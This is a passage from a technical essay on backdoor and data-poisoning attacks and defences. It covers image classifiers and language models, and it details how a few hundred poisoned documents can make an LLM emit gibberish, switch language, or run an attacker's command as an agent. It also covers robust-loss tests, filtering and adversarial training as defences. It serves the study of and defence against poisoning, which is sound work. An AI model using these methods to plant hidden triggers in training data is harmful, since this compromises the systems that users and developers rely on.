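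An attack can also be hard to learn without any conflict. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) study attacks that use one trigger but several target classes in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. In one version, a triggered image from each class gets the label of the next class in a list. The network can't fit these examples from the trigger alone, because it must recognise the original class to work out the new label. The researchers argue that, as the number of target classes grows, the backdoor is no longer necessarily easier to learn than ordinary classification.

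These attacks therefore need more poison. With 0.2% of the training set poisoned, the usual attack with one target class succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for five target classes and 43.8% for ten. But every poisoned image still carries the trigger, so no labels conflict and a flexible model class can fit them all. A harder backdoor may take longer to fit, which raises the training error temporarily but not the forced error.

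### When poison lowers training error

Poison can also make a dataset easier to fit than it was before the attack. Suppose half of the data are non-target inputs between 2 and 3, a quarter are target inputs between 0 and 1, and a quarter are target inputs between 4 and 5. No threshold fits this pattern. The best one lies between 3 and 4 and misclassifies the lower group of target inputs, for an error of 25%.

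If the attacker adds 10 to every target input in the training set, the target inputs lie above 10 while the non-target inputs still lie below 3, so any threshold between 3 and 10 makes no training errors. A learner who places the threshold at 6.5, the middle of the gap, will assign every clean input to the non-target class. The poison therefore lowers the training error from 25% to zero and raises the clean error from 25% to 50%.

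Yu and colleagues call this kind of trigger a shortcut. They define a trigger as a shortcut for a two-class dataset if no linear rule separates the classes until the attacker adds the trigger to one of them. The learner can then classify every training example correctly using the trigger, without learning what originally distinguished the classes.

"Unlearnable examples" rely on the same effect. Huang and colleagues introduced them in 2021 to stop other people from training on personal data. Before releasing photographs, their owner adds faint noise chosen to make the training loss low. A network can then fit the photographs by using the noise, so it learns little about their contents and does badly on clean images. Yu and colleagues cite later work that interprets this family of attacks as shortcuts.

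A backdoor attacker uses a shortcut more sparingly. If only a tenth of one class has the trigger, the network still has to learn the ordinary features of all the other images, so its clean accuracy stays high. It also learns the shortcut, which the attacker can use later.

#### How easy are the triggers to separate?

Yu and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell triggered CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, then added its average losses on the two groups. Guessing would give a total of 1.39. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, noise designed only to fool a clean network gave a total of 1.27, so the two-layer network could barely detect it. The trigger from their main experiment gave a total of 0.001.

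We can use this score to estimate the forced error. Each mistake has a loss of at least 0.69, so a total of 0.001 means that the share of triggered images the detector misses and the share of clean images it wrongly flags add up to at most about 0.15%. Suppose we combine the detector with a network trained on clean data, predicting the target class when the detector finds a trigger and using the network's answer otherwise. On the poisoned data, the combined model's error is at most about 0.15 percentage points higher than the clean network's error on clean data. This is much less than the one-point limit from counting, but it applies only to a model class large enough to contain the combined model.

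A trigger that is easy to fit isn't necessarily effective. One that Yu and colleagues designed purely as a shortcut had an even lower score of 0.0001 but succeeded only 30% of the time. Noise designed only to fool a clean network succeeded 22% of the time. The main trigger had both properties and succeeded 93% of the time, as Theorem 4.5 would suggest. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. At a limit of 32/255, noise that varied greatly from image to image still succeeded 80% of the time.

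### Language models and very small amounts of poison

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token in the training text is therefore an example, and its label is the token that follows it. The model makes an error when its top guess is wrong, which happens often even on clean text because many sentences could continue in several ways.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

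With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it didn't work reliably on any model. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the trigger abruptly began to produce gibberish in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models after they had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

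#### The ceiling for 250 documents

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. By the counting argument, they can raise the lowest achievable next-token error by at most 0.00016 percentage points, or about one extra mistake per 600,000 tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model, the poisoned share is 0.0035%, so the increase is at most 0.0035 percentage points.

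This ceiling holds for error rates, where each mistake counts as 1, but not for losses with no upper limit. The cross-entropy on a token grows without limit as the probability the model gives the correct token approaches zero, so a single example could dominate the average.

We can still limit the lowest achievable loss if the class contains a slightly more cautious model. Let r be the poisoned share of the tokens and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Take the model that fits the clean text best, and mix its predictions with a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, giving the guess a weight of r. Every token now has a probability of at least r/V, so no loss is greater than ln(V/r). The mixing adds only about r to the loss on each clean token. The average loss on the poisoned training set is therefore higher than the original clean loss by at most about

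$$r\left(1+\ln\frac{V}{r}\right).$$

For the 13-billion-parameter model, with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, this comes to about 0.00004. So this much poison can't force a large increase in average loss either, as long as the learner can avoid extremely confident predictions.

#### A backdoor that works without correct predictions

The gibberish attack is unusual because the model can learn the backdoor and still mispredict nearly all of the poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues generated the gibberish at random, so each next token is essentially unpredictable unless the model memorizes the documents.

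The model can learn that any token may follow the trigger. If it predicts ordinary prose, it might give the next gibberish token a probability of one in a billion, for a loss of about 20.7. If it gives equal probability to 200,000 tokens, the loss is about 12.2. The backdoor therefore lowers the loss on the poisoned text but leaves the error rate close to 100%. This also explains why Souly and colleagues measured success by how improbable the generated text became.

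They also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. German text is predictable, so the model can learn this backdoor in the usual way, by predicting the poisoned examples better. They continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model on data with different proportions of poison. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and the model rarely switched language without the trigger.

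#### Do a few hundred documents always suffice?

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or to more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training text, so an attacker might need to post about 190,000 comments to get 250 documents into a training set.

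A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that harder behaviours need more poison. The researchers tried to get models that operate a computer to run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then turned each model into an agent with ordinary training on clean data. They counted a prompt as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

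With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. After the initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for a model trained without poison. Those tests don't measure training error, but the poison could add at most 0.1 percentage points to the lowest achievable next-token error.

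The attack was much weaker with a rare trigger and less poison. In single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed. These figures are noisy. An intermediate amount of poison gave only 0.8%, and three runs at the 0.1% rate averaged 10.5%, about half the single-run figure.

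#### Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data always lowers the maximum training error that poisoning can force, because it shrinks the poisoned share of the data, but it doesn't always weaken the backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples did little on their own but created a backdoor when combined with similar clean examples.

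In one experiment in the full paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model instructed to answer in German generated lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on these lists still answered in English. When the training data also included lists the first model had generated for other users, without the German instructions, the second model answered in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael.

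Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the learner can attribute the German to either. A penalty on large weights favours attributing it to the task. Clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor any German, so only the trigger can explain the German.

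A small calculation shows how this can happen without any training error. Suppose the task contributes a feature of size 1, the trigger contributes a weaker feature of size 0.5, and every poisoned example should get a score of 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.8 for the task and 0.4 for the trigger, so a new prompt with the trigger but not the task scores only 0.2. If we add clean examples that have the task, no trigger and a target score of 0, the task's weight must be 0 and the trigger's must be 2, so the same prompt scores 1. The model fits its training data perfectly in both cases, but adding the clean examples makes the backdoor five times as strong.

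## Can high training error reveal a backdoor?

High training error can reveal a backdoor if the defender changes what counts as an error. Ordinary accuracy checks usually miss backdoors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in several standard classifiers worked on at least 96% of triggered images, yet clean accuracy on MNIST changed by less than 1.2 percentage points. The defender can instead count a training example as an error if adding any trigger makes the model predict something other than its recorded label. A relabeled, triggered example then conflicts with clean examples from its original class, which raises the lowest achievable training error.

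### Robust loss and adversarial training

Manoj and Blum start from a set F of allowed triggers, which includes the option of adding nothing. A model is wrong on an example if any trigger in F makes it predict something other than the recorded label. The robust loss is the share of examples it gets wrong in this sense:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{P\in F}\ \mathbf{1}\left[h(x'_i+P(x'_i))\neq y'_i\right].$$

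To see how this exposes a backdoor, suppose each input on the number line has a second feature that is 0 in all clean data, like a pixel that is always black. Out of every 100 examples, the attacker takes 10 from the non-target class, sets their second feature to 1 and relabels them as the target class. This leaves 40 clean non-target examples and 50 clean target examples. The rule "predict the target class if the first feature is above 1.5 or the second is above 0.5" fits all 100 examples, so the ordinary forced error is zero.

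Now let F contain the trigger that sets the second feature to 1. A clean non-target input at 0.37 must get the non-target label even with the trigger on, but the relabeled inputs around 0.37 have the trigger on and the target label. No model can label both groups correctly, so the attack acts as label noise, as if the trigger had size zero. Because the clean inputs outnumber the relabeled ones four to one, every model has a robust loss of at least 10% on the poisoned distribution.

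The conflict is even harder to avoid if the attacker adds triggered copies and leaves the originals in the training set. Each original requires one label for its triggered version, and the copy requires the other. Every model therefore gets at least one of the pair wrong, even if it can memorize any labels. (Theorem 6 used the same conflict for margin errors.)

Adversarial training tries to find a model with low robust loss. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a minimization with a maximization inside. For each training input, the method searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. The search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that increase the loss and pulls the input back whenever it leaves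 the allowed range.

### Accept the model or reject the data

Manoj and Blum's Theorem 14 turns this into a test. The learner finds the model with the lowest robust loss on the training set. If that loss is at most 2ε, where ε is the error the learner is willing to accept, the learner keeps the model. Otherwise, the learner rejects the data as corrupted. With probability at least 1 − δ, this defeats the attacker, given on the order of

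$$\frac{d_{\text{robust}}+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples. Here d_robust is the VC dimension of the robust loss class, which records, for each model, the examples on which some allowed trigger causes a mistake. It must be finite.

Manoj and Blum prove the theorem by contradiction, but there is also a direct argument that an accepted model is safe. Let L be the model's robust loss on the training set and r the poisoned share of that set. Even if all of the model's mistakes are on clean examples, its robust loss on them is at most L/(1 − r). For L = 4% and r = 10%, that is 4.4%. With enough data, the robust loss on fresh clean inputs is about the same. If half of those inputs are non-target, the trigger works on at most about 9% of the non-target inputs. The guarantee is much weaker when the non-target class is rare. Manoj and Blum allow it to be as small as 2% of the data, in which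 case a robust loss of 2% could mean that the trigger works on every non-target input.

Rejection is less informative. In the two-feature example, a learner with ε = 3% rejects the data because the lowest robust loss is 10%. Yet the rule that reaches this minimum, "predict the target class if the first feature is above 1.5", ignores the trigger, so the learner discards a good model.

Small amounts of poison don't cause rejection. If the true rule is robust to every trigger in F, it can be wrong only on poisoned examples, so the lowest robust loss is at most r. The learner then accepts whenever r is at most 2ε. This is safe in theory, because the accepted model still has low robust loss on clean data, but the defender can't use the test to detect a small attack.

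#### What the defender has to know

The theorem assumes that the learner knows F. If the defender expects small changes to every pixel and the attacker uses a sticker, a low robust loss does not rule out a backdoor triggered by the sticker.

It also assumes that triggers in F never change the true label of clean data. A defender who makes F too large as a precaution breaks this assumption. On the original number line, the classes are 1 apart. If F allows shifts of up to 0.6 in either direction, a non-target input at 0.95 and a target input at 2.05 can both reach 1.5, so no rule is robust on both. The lowest robust loss on the clean data is then 10%.

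Finally, the learner must be able to minimize robust loss, which Manoj and Blum say may be computationally intractable. It must also have enough data. For linear classifiers with 784 features, one per pixel in an MNIST image, and a suitable set of triggers, d_robust is at most 785. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 315,000 examples if the unstated constant is 1, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

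High training error can reveal a backdoor only if the poisoned examples also have wrong labels. If a clean-label attacker sets the second feature to 1 on some target inputs, the rule that ignores this feature still classifies every example correctly, so the attack doesn't raise the lowest robust loss. A learner who finds a model with low robust loss is still safe, but one who can't gets no warning that the data is poisoned.

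### The MNIST trials

Manoj and Blum tried the test on handwritten digits. They added a faint "X" to the top-left corner of images and labeled these images as a target digit. The poisoned images made up a share r of the training set, between 0% and 30%. (Manoj and Blum call this share α, but here α already means the poisoned fraction of the target class.) The trigger could change a pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the defender knew this limit.

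The experiment used a small convolutional network trained for two passes through the data, once normally and once adversarially with 40-step PGD. Robust training loss was estimated on 5,000 random training images, which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points.

With normal training, the error on the poisoned training set was 1% at every poisoning level. The backdoor worked essentially every time, even at the lowest non-zero level of 5%. Robust loss was 100% with or without poison, so a defender can't detect poisoning by measuring it on a normally trained network.

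The next table shows the adversarially trained networks with 0 as the target digit. The "expected" column is the robust training loss the network would have if its robust loss on clean images stayed at 9%, as it was without poison, and it got every poisoned image wrong.

| Poisoned share | Training error | Robust training loss | Expected | Robust test loss | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
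| 0% | 2% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| 5% | 7% | 13% | 14% | 9% | 0% |
| 15% | 17% | 24% | 23% | 11% | 1% |
| 20% | 22% | 27% | 27% | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 41% | 36% | 19% | 5% |

With up to 20% poison, the measured and expected losses are almost the same, so the networks seem not to have fit the poison, as if it were label noise. At 30%, the measured loss is five points higher than expected. Poisoning alone can't force this, because the network trained without poison would have had a loss of about 36%. Adversarial training produced a worse model, which was also less robust on test images.

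The ordinary training error in the second column gives a clearer signal than robust loss. Both rise by about one percentage point for each percentage point of poison, but ordinary training error starts from 2% instead of 9%. A defender could therefore train adversarially and then check the ordinary training error.

Results for the other target digits were similar. Clean test error was 2% without poison, 3% when the poisoned share was up to 20%, and 6% when it was 30%, so adversarial training reduced accuracy only slightly on this easy dataset.

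### Why other problems also raise the loss

Ordinary label noise could also trigger this test. If annotators mislabel 5% of a dataset at random, a robust model that predicts the correct digits is counted wrong on that 5%, just as it would be if 5% of the examples were backdoored. The defender can't distinguish the two cases by the total loss and has to look at the misclassified examples. If many of them have the same recorded label or the same odd mark, the defender could suspect a backdoor. Manoj and Blum likewise suggest inspecting the data by hand or cleaning it when the robust loss is high.

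Hard examples are a bigger problem on photographs. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained a ResNet adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. It classified 79.3% of clean test images correctly, but only 48.9% after a PGD attack, a robust loss of about 51%. When the robust loss is that high without poison, adding 1% of poisoned examples raises the lowest achievable robust loss by at most about half a percentage point, an increase that differences between training runs could easily hide.

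Most of this loss isn't forced either. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 54 steps apart, so some rule is robust to changes of 8 steps on the training set. Networks fail to learn such a rule because training is imperfect, and they also generalize poorly to changed test images. A defender observes only the loss that training reaches, which can be much higher than the minimum in Theorem 14. PGD can also underestimate the loss, because it may miss a change that would fool the model.

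Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because networks can become reasonably robust on its clean version, which makes a rise in robust loss easier to see. On a new dataset, the defender doesn't know what the loss would have been without poison.

### Filtering and robust learning

If the test rejects a dataset, the defender may want to remove the poison and try again. Manoj and Blum prove that removing enough poison and learning a robust model are nearly the same problem.

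Theorem 17 shows that a good filter is enough to learn a robust model. The filter can leave some poisoned examples in, but it must keep at least a share 1 − ε of the clean ones, and a robust loss on the order of ε must be achievable on the remaining data. The learner then minimizes robust loss on that data, and the same inequality as before shows that the resulting model is robust on clean inputs. The theorem applies when the poisoned share is at most 1/3 and ε is at most 10%.

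Theorem 18 goes the other way and builds a filter from a robust learning method. If the lowest robust loss is already small, the filter returns the data unchanged. Otherwise, it

1. splits the training set randomly into two halves,
2. trains a robust model on each half, and
3. deletes every example that the model from the other half gets wrong.

A robust model predicts the true label of a poisoned example despite the trigger. The filter deletes the example because this prediction differs from the recorded label. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the two classes are equally common, and each model has a robust error of 1% on clean data. The models then misclassify at most 2% of triggered non-target inputs, so on average the filter misses at most 20 poisoned examples. It also deletes at most about 90 of the 9,000 clean ones.

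This theorem covers poisoned shares up to r = 1/6. The robust learning method must tolerate a share of 2r, because one half of the data may by chance contain a higher share of poison than the whole. Manoj and Blum call the factor of two a limitation of their analysis.

The equivalence lets researchers work on whichever problem is easier, but it doesn't provide a working defence by itself, since each theorem assumes a solution to the other problem. The two problems are also computationally equivalent when robust loss is easy to minimize, as it is for linear classifiers with suitable sets of triggers.

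### High loss or low loss?

Practical filters often use training loss to decide which examples to drop, but some drop high-loss examples as likely poison and others drop low-loss ones. The choice depends on assumptions about the attack, which *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues every backdoor defence has to make.

Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization, which Manoj and Blum discuss, assumes that poisoned examples have higher loss. It repeatedly selects the training examples with the lowest loss and updates the model on them. Anti-Backdoor Learning instead assumes that the network fits poisoned examples unusually quickly. According to Guo and colleagues, it flags the examples with the lowest loss after 10 passes through the data, then adjusts the weights to raise the loss on those examples so that the network unlearns them.

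A defender who wrongly assumes that poisoned examples have the highest loss can increase the poisoned share of the data. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the defender drops the 1,000 with the highest loss. If the network has already learned the trigger, those may all be clean, and removing them would raise the poisoned share from 10% to 11.1%.

High training error can reveal a backdoor if the model can't use the trigger. In the two-feature example, a threshold on the first feature can't use the trigger, so its only training errors are the 10 relabeled inputs in every 100, and trimming high losses removes them. A more flexible rule that uses the second feature fits their new labels. The filter in Theorem 18 also drops badly fitted examples, but it first trains models that have to ignore the trigger, which makes it much safer to assume that the poisoned examples are the badly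 fitted ones.

Looking for data that the model fits quickly can miss the slowly learned backdoors that Guo and colleagues describe, such as those with cover samples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports a similar limit for its own defence, which uses a shortcut branch to absorb quickly learned patterns. The branch captures the backdoor faster when there is more poison, but a weak backdoor is harder to distinguish from clean patterns that are also easy to learn.

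Another defence, Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense, tries to make the high-loss assumption true. It learns image features without labels, then trains only the last layers with labels and treats high-loss examples as suspicious. A relabeled image of a bird still has the features of a bird, so its new label should be hard to fit. Guo and colleagues point out that this fails for clean-label attacks, because the triggered images come from the target class and the network can learn the trigger as one of that class's features.

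The paper's own method combines two checks. One assigns each example a label by comparing it with known clean images, then drops the example if its recorded label differs. This helps when the network learns the clean data first. The other makes the network unlearn examples whose internal features are far from those of the clean images, which helps when the backdoor is strong. In three benchmark attacks, accuracy stayed above 90% and attack success fell below 10%, while every competing defence left at least one attack with a success rate above 60%. The method needs about ten verified clean images per class.

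### Adversarial training on deep networks

Recent experiments suggest that adversarial training often leaves backdoors in place. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) studies semantic backdoors, where an unrelated kind of image acts as the trigger. The poisoned models, some of them adversarially trained with perturbation limits of 4/255 or 8/255, were as accurate as clean models, and the backdoor's success rate was almost as high as their accuracy on ordinary images. Training with robust loss should not prevent this, because a small change to a clean image doesn't turn it into an entirely different kind of image, so the backdoor examples never conflict with the clean ones.

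Faint triggers can also survive adversarial training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested it against their own attack, which uses an invisible clean-label trigger. On three CIFAR-10 networks, attack success fell from 81–98% to 64–90%, and clean accuracy fell by five to seven points. They conclude that the backdoor resists adversarial training. The trained networks still misclassified about 40% of images under a PGD attack, so they were far from the low robust loss that Theorem 14 requires.

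Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training examples by adding a small patch to images from the target class and leaving their labels unchanged.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, normal → adversarial | Backdoor success, normal → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% → 98.8% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% → 79.3% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

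This kind of adversarial training only prepares the network for small changes to every pixel, whereas a patch changes a few pixels by a lot. Weng and colleagues argue that the training also makes the network rely less on fragile details and more on bold, stable features, such as a patch that always appears with the same label.

Gao and colleagues found that how well adversarial training defends against a backdoor depends on the type and size of the changes the defender trains against. With a clean-label patch on 0.5% of CIFAR-10, training against pixel changes of up to 12/255 left attack success at 100%. At 16/255, attack success fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels around instead of changing their values, also brought attack success close to zero and kept clean accuracy at about 85%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving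 the pixels distorts the patch, so the network learns not to depend on it.

Spatial training did not stop a trigger blended faintly across the whole image, but training against pixel changes of 4/255 cut that attack's success rate from 98% to 5%. In the later journal version, Gao and colleagues report that spatial training also failed against relabeled patches when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

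A defender rarely knows the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combined training lowered average attack success from 97% to 2%, but it also lowered average clean accuracy from 94% to 82%. With Anti-Backdoor Learning, average attack success was 61% in their tests. On CIFAR-100, the combined training lowered accuracy from roughly 76% to 56%, and one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time.

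Proofs also exist for triggers with a known limit on how much they change an input, but they cover only small attacks. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) assumes such a limit for each poisoned training input and each test input. Its certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model is proven to classify correctly under any attack within those limits. On a two-digit version of MNIST with 2% of the training set poisoned, certified accuracy was just over 45%, whereas an earlier method gave no useful guarantee above 0.5% poisoning.
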